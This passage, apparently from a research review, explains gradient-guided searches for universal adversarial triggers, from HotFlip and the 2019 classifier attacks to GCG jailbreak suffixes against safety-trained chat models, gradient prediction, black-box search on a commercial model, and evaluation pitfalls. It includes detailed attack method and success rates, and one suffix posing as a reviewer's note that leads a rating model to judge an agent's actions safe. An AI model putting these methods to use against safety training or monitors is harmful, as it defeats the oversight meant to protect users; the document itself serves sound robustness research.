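Penalizing distance is reasonable in principle because the linear estimate becomes less reliable further away, but the step size is hard to choose. If it is too small, the projection keeps returning the same word. If it is very large, the penalty disappears and the method becomes HotFlip's ranking. Wallace and colleagues found that ranking by the linear estimate converged faster, and used it for all their experiments.

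The rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues shows a much larger gap. The projection method, which takes a small step and moves to the nearest word, left the classifier with 68.0% accuracy on positive reviews and 39.0% on negative ones, against 8.6% and 9.3% for the 2019 search. But projection as they describe it goes straight to one word, while the 2019 search runs the model on a shortlist before choosing. Random candidates with exact testing also beat projection on both positive and negative reviews without using the gradient, so much of the gap probably comes from the testing rather than from how the two methods use the gradient.

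## Later search procedures

Most searches published since 2019 still use gradients to shortlist tokens and then test them by computing the exact loss. They differ in how they allocate these tests, how many losses they add together, and how much access to the model they require.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*AutoPrompt* (2020) adapted the 2019 search to write prompts that draw out what a language model already knows. Each step of its search works on one position of the trigger, shortlists the tokens with the best predicted effect there, and tests them. GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced for attacks on chat models, no longer fixes the position in advance:

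1. Run the model forward and backward on the current trigger to get the gradient at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
3. Draw $B$ single-token changes at random. Each draw picks a position and then a token from its shortlist, with equal chances throughout.
4. Run the model on all $B$ changed triggers to get their exact losses.
5. Make the one with the lowest loss the new trigger, and return to step 1.

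Zou and colleagues used triggers of 20 tokens, with $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 steps. The shortlists then hold 5,120 possible changes, and each step tests about a tenth of them.

A left-to-right sweep can replace every token in one pass, whereas GCG replaces one token per step. But GCG computes a new gradient after every replacement, so its shortlists are always based on the current trigger. The sweep also tests replacements at each position in turn, even where the token is already good, while GCG makes whichever tested change helps most, regardless of position.

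GCG keeps only one sequence, so it has no beam to help it find pairs of tokens that work only together. It can still find some of these pairs, because step 5 replaces the old trigger without comparing its loss with the new one's. In the earlier two-token example, if GCG tests $ba$ and $ab$ from $aa$, it moves to $ba$ even though the loss rises slightly, and can reach the best pair, $bb$, in the next step. (If a draw picks the token already in place, $aa$ is itself a candidate and GCG stays there.) Because the loss can rise, researchers usually keep the trigger from the step with the lowest loss, which may not be the last step.

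Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt's one-position rule, giving both the same number of tests per step. GCG made the chat model Vicuna-7B output an exact target string for 88% of strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%. The difference was small on an easier task, finding a single trigger for 25 requests to Vicuna, where GCG reached 100% and AutoPrompt 96%. The comparison may slightly favour GCG, because one position with a shortlist of 256 allows at most 256 different changes, so some of AutoPrompt's 512 tests would be repeats. Still, Su and colleagues also found that spreading the tests over all positions helped on retrievers.

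### Adding up losses over prompts

To make a trigger universal, GCG adds up the loss over several prompts and, if the attacker wants, over several models:

$$\sum_{M} \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_{M,j}(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{M,j}(a)$ is the loss of the target output for prompt $j$ on model $M$ when the trigger is $a$. The search sums the gradients to make the shortlists and sums the exact losses to choose among the tested changes.

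Zou and colleagues limit each prompt's gradient to a length of at most 1 before adding the gradients together. Otherwise, a prompt with a very large gradient could fill the shortlists with tokens that work only for that prompt. The search does not limit the exact losses it uses to pick a replacement, so a prompt on which the trigger does badly still counts heavily in that choice.

Each added prompt or model increases the computation needed per step. Testing 512 candidate triggers on 25 prompts with one model takes 12,800 runs per step. Zou and colleagues reduce the number of runs early in the search by starting with one prompt and adding the next only when the trigger works on all the earlier ones. They report that this also produces better triggers than using every prompt from the start.

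### Adding up losses over models

Wallace and colleagues had already combined models in 2019, averaging the gradients of two classifiers for one attack on sentence pairs. This was possible because both classifiers used the same public word embeddings, GloVe. Chat models each have their own embedding table, often with vectors of different lengths, so their embedding gradients cannot simply be added.

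GCG avoids this problem by using the one-hot form of the gradient, which has one entry per vocabulary token regardless of the length of the model's embedding vectors. Zou and colleagues combined the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and in another run added two sizes of Guanaco, a chat model built on the same base model.

The entries line up only if the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If entry 5,000 stands for "cat" in one model and for a comma in another, adding the two entries is meaningless. When Meade and colleagues built triggers on safety-trained models, they could combine two sizes of Llama 2 but could not add Gemma or Starling models, which use other tokenizers.

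The tokenizers may also split the same text into different numbers of pieces, so matching up the two lists would not be enough. *FUSE-ing Language Models* (Williams and Kolter, 2024) gives the example of "Happy", which one model might read as a single token and another as "Ha" and "ppy". The gradient for the word is then one vector in the first model and two in the second.

Their remedy starts from the case where two models share a tokenizer but not an embedding table. If $X$ holds the one-hot vectors of a text and $V_1$ is the first model's table, the text's embeddings are $E_1 = XV_1$. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse $V_1^+$, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square table has, approximately recovers $X$. The second model's embeddings are therefore roughly

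$$E_2 \approx E_1 V_1^+ V_2$$

The product $V_1^+ V_2$ is a small matrix that is computed only once and can map a gradient from one model to the other. For models with different tokenizers, Williams and Kolter apply the same idea to whole words, since the tokenizers they consider all preserve word boundaries. They tested the method on image captioning, so it is unclear how well it would work for a trigger search.

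Exact tests on mixed models are easier, because the attacker can convert each candidate to text and retokenize it for each model. However, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that token probabilities from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable, and that one solution is to compare the probabilities of whole byte strings. Otherwise, a loss averaged per token would depend partly on how many tokens each model splits the target into.

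### The same search with other objectives

Nothing in GCG depends on the target being harmful, and two projects from 2026 use it, or a close relative, for other purposes.

Cardoso and colleagues, whose measurements of the gradient estimate appear above, studied what individual features inside Gemma 2 2B respond to. Researchers usually run a model over a large body of text and look at the passages that activate a feature most. This takes a lot of computation, and if two patterns always occur together in the text, it doesn't show which one the feature detects. A search can instead construct a text to maximise the feature's activation.

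Their method, ADAPT, first grows several short texts by adding tokens that the model considers likely. It then improves them by replacing tokens, taking some candidates from GCG and others from the model's predictions. The texts are ten tokens long, and a run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. The researchers tested 486 features from six layers, chosen to vary in how often they activate and how wide a range of text activates them. ADAPT produced a stronger activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features. It also beat a gradient-free search, which uses only the model's predictions, on 84.0%. GCG did better than the gradient-free search in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which suggests that each source of candidates helps where the other fails.

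The objective can also combine features. A search that combined a feature that responds to Marvel films with one that responds to magnets found a text containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character).

Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used GCG to make models answer from a supplied document. Language models sometimes reject a document that contradicts what they learned in training. When a passage says the BBC develops macOS, for example, Llama 3.1 8B responds that Apple does. The researchers placed a 20-token suffix between the passage and the question, and chose its tokens to minimise the model's loss on the passage's answer.

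They tested three models on invented passages, using only those that each model rejected without a suffix, so the baseline success rate was zero. An AI judge read every answer in full and did not count those that mentioned the passage's claim only to deny it. The table gives the share of answers that followed the passage.

| Text added to the passage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
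| Suffix optimised for that passage | 100% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Best of ten written instructions | 96.0% | 68.9% | 99.4% |
| Twenty random tokens | 29.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% |

The instruction had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of the ten after seeing the results. The suffixes still worked on 88% to 95% of passages of real web text with one name changed, far more than the instructions did.

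A suffix could score this well by supplying the answer itself, without making the model rely on the passage. To check, Ho and colleagues kept each suffix and blanked out the planted answer in the passage. The models then gave that answer only 12% to 15% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with another name, Llama gave the new name in 90% of cases, Mistral in 74% and Gemma in 59%. Most of the suffixes' effect therefore depends on the passage, though this is less clear for Gemma.

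The suffixes had little effect beyond what they were optimized for. On Llama, a suffix built for one question worked on only 16% of questions that followed from the planted fact, such as which country the developer of macOS is based in. Adding five or six such questions to the loss raised the rate to 68% on questions not used in the search. When the original question was repeated later in the conversation, Llama usually went back to its own answer unless the loss included the repetition.

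Ho and colleagues also built one universal suffix per model from 20 passages. When the search used all 20 from the start, the suffix worked on new passages 96.9% of the time for Llama, 85.9% for Mistral and 90.8% for Gemma. When the search added passages gradually, as Zou and colleagues recommend, the rates were 97.7%, 81.9% and 80.0%. The gradual search adds a passage only after the first token of the answer is right for every earlier passage, so one difficult passage can delay the rest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small difference on Llama could easily be chance, but the gap on Gemma makes it doubtful that adding passages gradually is better in general.

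The purpose here is benign, but the same suffix could help someone spread misinformation through a document. All the test passages that contradicted the models were false.

### Predicting the gradient

GCG needs a backward pass at every step. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace it with a guess based on the forward pass. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a vector called a hidden state. The researchers take the hidden state $h$ from an intermediate layer and estimate the gradient at the token's embedding as

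$$\nabla_e \mathcal{L} \approx A h + b$$

They fit the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ by linear regression on examples whose true gradient they have computed. The hidden state of a trigger token contains no information about the target output, because the target comes later in the text. The regression can therefore learn only which directions tend to help for a given kind of target, and it needs refitting for each new model, objective or type of prompt.

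The GCG version uses the predicted gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and exact tests to choose among them. A poor prediction can therefore waste tests but cannot by itself cause a bad token to be selected. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the success rate went from 49.4% with true gradients to 50.9% with predicted ones for Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.2% to 19.4% for Llama-2-7B, and from 5.0% to 4.4% for Qwen3-4B. These differences are within the margin of error. The search ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predicted gradients.

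The lower quality of predicted gradients becomes apparent when no exact test follows. Ciosek and colleagues also tried an attack that shifts all the embeddings of a prompt in one step, without turning them back into words. On Qwen3-4B, using predicted gradients raised the speed from 5.1 to 60.5 attempts per second and lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%, which still gives over six times as many successes per second. With several smaller steps, the prediction errors seemed to build up, and true gradients succeeded far more often.

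For universal triggers, the time saved is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A threefold gain in speed means that the backward pass took up about two thirds of the original running time. But the GCG runs in these experiments lasted only seconds each, and a search with 512 exact tests per step spends nearly all its time on the tests, so removing the backward pass would save little. Fitting the regression also takes time. In one of the embedding experiments it took between 160 and 260 seconds, which was recovered only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks. Ciosek and colleagues ran many attacks because they built a separate suffix for each prompt, but someone who wants one universal trigger may not run enough to recover the fitting time.

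### Searching without training data

The 2019 search needs example inputs, which may be unavailable if a company publishes a classifier but keeps its training data private. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) generate substitutes from the classifier itself. They start with a string such as "the the the" and use the gradient search to find words that maximize the classifier's confidence in one label. They call the resulting text a class impression. For positive film reviews, the impressions are strings of praise words such as "energizes", "captivated" and "enthrall". They collect a few hundred impressions per task by varying the length and the starting words, then run an ordinary trigger search using the impressions in place of real inputs.

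Triggers found with impressions worked about as well as those found with real data. For film reviews, the search used 300 impressions instead of 900 real sentences. Each method found a three-word trigger that cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, and the two triggers differed in only one word. For sentence pairs, the search used 400 impressions instead of 9,000 examples. Both methods found the word "nobody", which cut accuracy from about 91% to 0.06% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The impressions for this task were gibberish, so impressions evidently don't need to resemble real inputs. Results were weaker on a third task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the triggers cut accuracy from 95% to 45% for one label and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other.

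Singla and colleagues present this as a realistic attack on services such as Google's, which return only scores. Their search needs no data, but it still computes gradients at the embeddings, so it requires white-box access to a copy of the model.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can still search for triggers if those outputs include probabilities. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate triggers, makes small random changes to them, queries the model with the changed versions, and keeps the best-scoring ones. The random changes replace the shortlist, and the returned probability replaces the exact test. To make the trigger universal, the attacker averages the score over several inputs, as in the white-box searches.

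*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) searched for universal triggers against Jev, a commercial model that writes no text. Jev answers a fixed question about a document, such as whether an email mentions a course, by giving a probability for each permitted answer. The search scored each suffix by its average effect on ten documents and excluded words that named the subject of the question, so that the correct answer stayed the same. One suffix per dataset changed the answer for 43% of documents that the search had not used, while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 3% to 67% across datasets.

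The method is practical because Jev replies in about a third of a second. A search of 2,000 queries for a single document took about two minutes. The method also depends on the probabilities. If a service returned only "yes" or "no", most small changes would not change the answer, so there would be little evidence of which candidates were getting closer.

### How much depends on luck

GCG draws its candidates at random, so two runs with the same settings can produce different triggers. Meade and colleagues built three triggers for each model or group of models, allowing up to 24 hours per trigger. Two of the three triggers they optimised jointly on Llama 2 7B and 13B produced no harmful responses from either model. They could not find a good trigger in most runs on safety-trained models, and they ask researchers to report how many runs they did to get a result.

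Luck matters much less when the task is easy. When Ho and colleagues repeated their search for single-passage suffixes with different random draws, the success rates changed by no more than two percentage points. The features that Cardoso and colleagues studied were more like the safety-trained models, with runs from an identical start often finishing far apart. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Breadth Beats Depth* that dividing a fixed amount of computation among several short runs gave better results than using it all on one long run.

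## Which tokens the search may use

A search over the whole vocabulary may find a trigger that works simply because of its ordinary meaning. Suppose an attacker wants a film-review classifier to label negative reviews positive, and the search returns the word "amazing". If the classifier labels "amazing" followed by a complaint about the plot as positive, this may not be an error, because the text does contain praise. Wallace and colleagues call such triggers degenerate. The objective doesn't rule them out, since the loss depends only on what the classifier predicts. The search even tends to favour them, because the classifier learned to respond to these words during training.

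A successful trigger therefore has to change the prediction and leave the correct answer alone. If $y^*(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the trigger $a$ fools the model on $x$ only when

$$f(a;\,x) = \tilde{y} \quad\text{and}\quad y^*(a;\,x) = y^*(x) \neq \tilde{y}$$

A computer can check the prediction $f$, but checking $y^*$ usually takes a human reader. To test HotFlip's character changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers sort 600 news stories by topic, half of them altered so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the clean stories and 85.7% on the altered ones, so the changes rarely affected the meaning. Swapping words is more likely to change the meaning. If "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie", a classifier should change its label. Most work on universal triggers doesn't test for this with readers and instead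 restricts which tokens the search may use.

### Barring sentiment words

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words in a published lexicon of opinion words. The search then found "zoning tapping fiennes" for positive reviews and "comedy comedy blutarsky" for negative ones. The second trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Fiennes is an actor's surname, and Blutarsky is a character in a film comedy. Adding either trigger doesn't change the review's opinion of the film, so the correct label should stay the same.

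When Arockiaraj and colleagues reran the 2019 search with opinion words available, it returned "sucks lifeless lifeless". They also tried a few triggers written by hand, and "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 37.8%. That is not far from the 29.1% that "zoning tapping fiennes" reached on a different classifier. A low accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of a flaw until one has read the trigger.

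The lexicon also has gaps. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, barred the same kind of sentiment words and ran the 2019 search as a comparison for their own method. That search found "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews, which cut accuracy from 82.6% to 9.1%. "Riveting" is praise when it describes a film. No list can include every word that carries an opinion in some context, and the search looks among the remaining words for those the classifier treats as most positive. The lexicon makes false successes rarer, but someone still has to check the triggers for opinion words it missed.

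### Printable characters

The attack on the ELMo classifier builds a four-character word. Wallace and colleagues restricted it to ASCII characters 33 to 126, which are the unaccented letters, the digits and common punctuation. This leaves out the space, symbols such as "£", and the special markers that ELMo uses for the start and end of a word. The 94 permitted characters give about 78 million possible triggers. The word "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" lowered it on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

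This restriction ensures that a person can type the trigger, but it doesn't ensure that the trigger leaves the text's correct label unchanged, because "good" and "poor" are also made of four permitted characters. The two published triggers preserve the label only because the search happened to settle on meaningless strings. Ebrahimi and colleagues' rule for HotFlip would have excluded such words, since it allowed a character change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary.

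### A fixed answer

In question answering, the search may alter only the tokens around the planted answer. The original paragraph stays whole, so it still contains the true answer. If the free tokens formed a phrase such as "the battle took place in", the paragraph would support two answers, but the published triggers are mostly question words and punctuation and make no such claim. A smaller problem is that when the planted answer to a "where" question is New York and the true answer is also New York, a correct response counts as a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues say that their planted answers are not frequent ones, so such cases should be few.

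Fixing the answer also lets researchers measure what the search contributed, by planting the answer alone for comparison. The table gives the share of questions for which the model returned exactly the planted answer. It uses the triggers built on two copies of the model.

| Question type | Planted answer alone | With optimised tokens around it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 34.4% |
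| When | 28.6% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 42.9% |

For "when" questions, a date alone produces most of the trigger's effect. But the surrounding tokens can also work with a different answer. Replacing only "new york", the answer used in the search, with "los angeles" raised the success rate for "where" questions to 49.2%.

### Words that name the subject

Liu and colleagues attacked Jev, the commercial model that answers fixed questions about documents, and gave each question its own list of forbidden words. For "Is this news text about sports?", the list includes "sport", "team", "league" and "coach". They argue that a suffix without such words cannot add or remove a mention of the subject, so it cannot change the correct answer.

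The label is protected because the search draws on only about 110 words, nearly all of them words for instructions, punctuation or framing such as "question" and "category", along with occasional random strings. The list of banned words would not be enough on its own, because it omits words such as "football" and "goal", which a gradient search over a full vocabulary would probably find.

The direction of the attack also helps keep the correct answer unchanged. Every target was a document for which the correct answer was "yes", and the suffix had to produce a "no". Adding text cannot delete a mention of a subject, so the correct answer remained "yes". The reverse direction is harder to test because added text can create a mention. In a separate test with hand-written messages, Liu and colleagues tried to get Jev to answer that an email did mention a machine learning course. They had to leave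 out 320 of these comparisons because the added sentence could itself count as a mention.

Some suffixes that the search found include the words "not mentioned". This claim about the document is false, but an email that mentions a course still mentions it even if the last line denies it. The case is less clear for one suffix used on records of AI agents' actions, which Jev rates from "clearly authorized and safe" to seriously harmful. The suffix is a note from a supposed reviewer who reports finding the actions safe. The note doesn't change what the agent did, but the rating depends partly on authorisation, so a reader who believed the note could reasonably give a milder rating. This suffix meets the condition only if we assume that Jev should distrust text from third parties.

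Liu and colleagues accept that the guarantee fails for sentiment, because an added remark can change the opinion a review expresses. A suffix found on film reviews changed the answer for 13 of 30 new reviews, and they left this result out of all their totals.

### Whether "nobody" is a fair trigger

The most effective trigger on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, is the word "nobody", which is hard to defend by this standard. The attacker adds it to the second sentence of a pair, called the hypothesis, and leaves the first, the premise, unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" follows from the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage", so the correct label is "entailment". With the trigger, the hypothesis becomes "nobody a man is playing an instrument". This is ungrammatical, but a reader who had to guess might well take it to mean that nobody is playing,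 which contradicts the premise. One of the models tested by Wallace and colleagues labelled 99.4% of such pairs "contradiction".

Other SNLI triggers have a milder form of the same defect. Adding "sad" changed the prediction to "neutral", the label for a hypothesis that may or may not be true, on 94% of the entailment pairs. If the new hypothesis is read as being about a sad man, "neutral" is correct, because the premise gives no information about his mood. An added word can easily break an entailment, because the premise has to support that word too, but it is unlikely to remove a contradiction. Consistent with this, the best triggers cut accuracy on entailment pairs to almost zero, but on contradictions by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect another cause, which could operate alongside this one. They think the models are biased towards "entailment"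 when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot exploit that bias.

There is also evidence that the models do err. In the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues, "nobody" reduced an SNLI model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%, but "mars" also reduced it to 0.12% and "sisters", found by random drawing, to 0.6%. Neither "mars" nor "sisters" negates anything. However, accuracy does not show which wrong label the model chose, and "neutral" would be defensible for a hypothesis that mentions Mars.

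Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied the problem in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They searched for single words to put in front of the claim. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers (three for each way of changing one label into another) were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". They argue that putting "none" in front of a supported claim produces a claim that the evidence refutes, so a model that answers "refutes" is right. By the same reasoning, the SNLI result is good evidence that a single word can dominate the model's decision, but much weaker evidence that the decision is wrong.

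### Similarity limits

One way to exclude "nobody" without listing every negation is to require that the altered text stay close in meaning to the original. When Ebrahimi and colleagues extended HotFlip from characters to words, they allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. They also did not replace common function words. Few swaps met these conditions, so they could alter only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In some of these, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review, which was still negative after the change.

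A universal trigger is an addition and replaces nothing, so there is no old word to compare it with. Atanasova and colleagues compared the whole claim before and after the addition. They used a second model, trained to score how similar two sentences are on a scale that ends at 5, and ranked candidate words by

$$(e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e \mathcal{L} + (o' - o)\cdot\nabla_o \mathcal{L}'$$

The first term is HotFlip's estimate for the fact checker. In the second term, $o$ and $o'$ are the embeddings of the old and new words in the similarity model, and $\mathcal{L}'$ is low when that model gives the two claims its highest score.

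With the similarity term, only 1 of the 18 strongest triggers was a negation, but the attack became far weaker. The fact checker was tested on supported claims that the trigger should turn into refuted ones. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.938 without a trigger. The ten best triggers from the ordinary search lowered it to 0.060 on average, while those found with the similarity term lowered it only to 0.702, a drop roughly three quarters smaller.

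The similarity limit may exclude fair triggers along with unfair ones, because the similarity model is itself a neural network and may give low scores to odd but harmless words. So three quarters of the original success was not necessarily false. Similarity is also an indirect measure of whether the correct label has changed, which was a problem for *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) too. To teach chatbots to recognise requests they cannot handle, *OutFlip* aimed to generate text whose correct label changes while the prediction stays the same. It reversed HotFlip's limit and swapped in words with a similarity below 0.3. But it skipped any sentence in which the word to be replaced was not typical of the sentence's label, because even a very different word might then leave the correct label unchanged.

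### Text that splits into different tokens

When a trigger is written out as text, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens from the ones the search chose. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives an example in which the search chooses "abc" and "def", but the tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". Some services accept lists of tokens directly, so the problem doesn't show up during the search, but the resulting trigger can't be reproduced with ordinary text.

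To see how the remedies differ, suppose that the trigger's first token is "abc" and that the search has three candidates for the second.

| Candidate | Loss with the chosen tokens | Printed text | Tokens when read again | Loss with those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "def" | 0.8 | "abcdef" | "abcd", "ef" | 1.5 |
| "ghi" | 1.0 | "abcghi" | "abc", "ghi" | 1.0 |
| "jk" | 1.2 | "abcjk" | "abcjk" | 0.9 |

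A search that ignores the tokenizer picks "def" for its loss of 0.8, but the attacker ends up with a loss of 1.5. The 2019 remedy is to split the printed trigger into tokens again. If the search does this before scoring each candidate, it uses the losses in the last column and picks "jk". The trigger is now one token long instead of two, so the search has to adjust its positions. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* also splits the text again before scoring, and reports no effect on the success rate.

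The later remedy is to discard any candidate that does not survive the round trip. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, write the requirement as

$$\text{tok}(\text{dec}(a)) = a$$

where "dec" turns tokens into text and "tok" turns text into tokens. Only "ghi" passes, so the search accepts a loss of 1.0 and misses the better text "abcjk". In return, the trigger keeps its length, which makes it simple to test hundreds of candidates together. Public code for GCG applies this filter by default.

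Filtering the vocabulary before the search solves part of the problem. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), a study of tokens that distort text embeddings, calls a token "unreachable" if its own text encodes to something else, and removes such tokens before its search begins. This filter does not catch "abc" and "def", since each may encode correctly on its own. Even the full round trip can miss a merger between the trigger's first token and the last letters of the user's text if it is applied only to the trigger. A universal trigger follows many different texts, but attackers can reduce this risk by starting it after a space or, as Liu and colleagues did, after a blank line.

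There is little data on how often the round trip fails for triggers. For ordinary model output, *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) found a mismatch in 4.1% of a small Qwen model's answers to school mathematics problems, and in 5.2% when the problems were formatted as chat. Triggers are much shorter than those answers, which leaves less room for mismatches, but a gradient search doesn't favor the usual combinations of tokens that a model tends to write.

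Requiring real text can weaken an attack considerably. Baser and colleagues looked for a fixed prefix that makes a model recall facts that someone had overwritten in its weights. A prefix of freely adjustable embeddings, which no one could type, recovered 80.1% of facts not used in training. A text prefix found with GCG under the round-trip rule recovered 49.0%. The two versions used somewhat different losses, so the gap is not due only to the text requirement.

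### Readable triggers

"Zoning tapping fiennes" keeps the label but looks strange. Song and colleagues calculated that its words appear on average 14 times in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of a normal review. A reader can spot such a trigger, and a filter can detect it by its high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text low probability.

Their own method searches only whole phrases produced by a text generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search adjusts those numbers along the gradient to raise the classifier's loss, but keeps them close to their starting values because distant values produce gibberish. It repeats this from 256 starting points and picks the phrase with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low GPT-2 loss. The table compares the classifier's accuracy under these triggers and those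 from the 2019 search, with sentiment words barred for both.

| Reviews | Trigger length | Readable trigger | 2019 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (89.0% without a trigger) | 3 words | 43.0% | 18.9% |
| | 5 words | 25.9% | 10.7% |
| | 8 words | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative (82.6% without a trigger) | 3 words | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| | 5 words | 17.1% | 5.3% |
| | 8 words | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Requiring readable triggers weakened the attack by 6 to 24 percentage points, with the largest loss for the short trigger on positive reviews. Song and colleagues nevertheless see no inherent trade-off between readability and attack strength. Among 256 eight-word candidates for negative reviews, the correlation between accuracy and GPT-2 loss was only −0.08. But all of these candidates came from the generator and were already fairly natural, so the correlation does not measure how much attack strength was lost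 by using the generator. It suggests only that choosing the most natural of the generator's phrases weakens the attack little. When the researchers ignored naturalness in this final choice, accuracy fell by less than one additional point.

The phrases are only moderately natural. One of the eight-word triggers is "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". In a survey, raters judged text with these triggers natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the 2019 triggers and 83% for untouched text.

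The raters judged whether the text sounded natural, but they were not asked whether the correct label had changed. This matters a great deal on SNLI, where adding a trigger can change the label. The readable trigger "he was jailed" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.8% to 0.06%, but a hypothesis that begins with those words no longer follows from a premise about something else, so the model is right to reject the entailment. Nonsense triggers are less likely to cause this problem because they are less likely to add a claim.

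Arockiaraj and colleagues, in work posted in May 2026, kept the 2019 search and added filters. From 100 candidates at each position, they retained words that fit common three-word patterns such as adverb, adjective, noun. A beam of five sequences then competed on the score

$$\text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

A higher score is better, and perplexity is measured with GPT-2. The constant 5 does not affect the ranking. The perplexity term has little effect except in extreme cases, since a perplexity difference of 1,000 changes the score by only 0.05, but some sequences reached a perplexity near 100,000.

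The resulting triggers cut accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. The plain 2019 search had reached 8.6% and 9.3%, so on these numbers making the triggers readable barely weakened the attack. They stayed effective because the search was allowed to use sentiment words, and could therefore find grammatical phrases that state the opposite opinion, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". A classifier that follows these phrases may be reading correctly. The experiment also covers a single task and trigger length, measures accuracy on parts of the development set, and includes no human ratings of how natural the phrases sound. The researchers did not test the gradient search with the part-of-speech filter but without the perplexity term, so the contribution of each is unknown.

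Atanasova and colleagues tried to generate readable claims that kept their intended labels. They trained GPT-2 to write a new claim about a piece of evidence, using at least one trigger word. They discarded claims that a separate model judged to have the wrong label, then labelled the remaining 312 by hand. The fact checker misclassified one of these claims, "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", even though the evidence supports it almost word for word. The fact checker's F1 score fell from 0.866 on the original claims to 0.635 on claims built from the similarity-limited triggers and 0.534 on claims built from the others. Even after filtering, the claims often lacked the intended label; the hand labels matched the intended ones with an F1 of only about 0.59. The method is also less universal, because the attacker needs a new claim for every piece of evidence.

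## How triggers are tested on inputs they were not built from

A trigger search lowers the loss on a batch of examples, but a low loss on those examples does not show that the trigger works on others. If the batch is small, the search may find words that happen to work on those texts. Researchers therefore test the finished trigger on held-out inputs, which were not used to build it, and count how often it causes the target output.

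### What a sound test compares

A good test reports results without a trigger, and also with a random or neutral sequence of the same length. Suppose a three-word trigger is meant to make a classifier call positive reviews negative, and with the trigger added, the classifier calls 70 of 100 held-out positive reviews negative. If it gets 12 of them wrong without any trigger, the added words account for at most 58 of the errors. Some of those 58 may come from the mere presence of extra text. If three random words raise the number of errors from 12 to 20, the choice of words accounts for about 50 of the 70.

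The random sequence must be unselected. Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the random words with the lowest loss, so their random baseline does not show what arbitrary words would do.

A search should be run more than once because two runs can produce triggers of very different strength. Reporting only the best of several runs exaggerates the effect if the researchers picked it by its score on the test inputs. For example, a classifier might get about 10 of 100 inputs wrong without any trigger. If ten triggers that have no effect were each tested on 100 such inputs, and the errors varied independently from one trigger to the next, the best of the ten would typically show about 15 errors. Even without this kind of luck, the best result can be far from typical. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the planted answer in their "when" trigger ten times, the success rate averaged 21.2%,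 but the best shuffle reached 38.0%, almost as high as the original order.

Held-out inputs can also be too similar to the inputs used to build the trigger. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Their data contained 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts. Clauses from the same contract may share wording, so they split the data by contract, using 40 contracts to train the classifier, 40 to build triggers and 20 to test them.

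Researchers also have to define what counts as a success. It can be any wrong label, one exact answer or a harmful reply, and the same outputs can give very different success rates under different definitions.

### The 2019 classifiers

For classification, Wallace and colleagues built each trigger on the development part of a dataset and measured it on the test part, so their results are on unseen text. On positive film reviews, a three-word trigger lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy was 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

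The rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues is harder to interpret because they scored their triggers on the development set, which the original study used to build its triggers. Their accuracies correspond to 444 positive reviews, of which the classifier still recognised 38 with the trigger from the gradient search and 50 with the one from the random search. With only one trigger from each search, that difference could easily be chance. Of the 428 negative reviews, the classifier recognised 40 and 87 respectively. That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of reviews, though another run might still have narrowed it.

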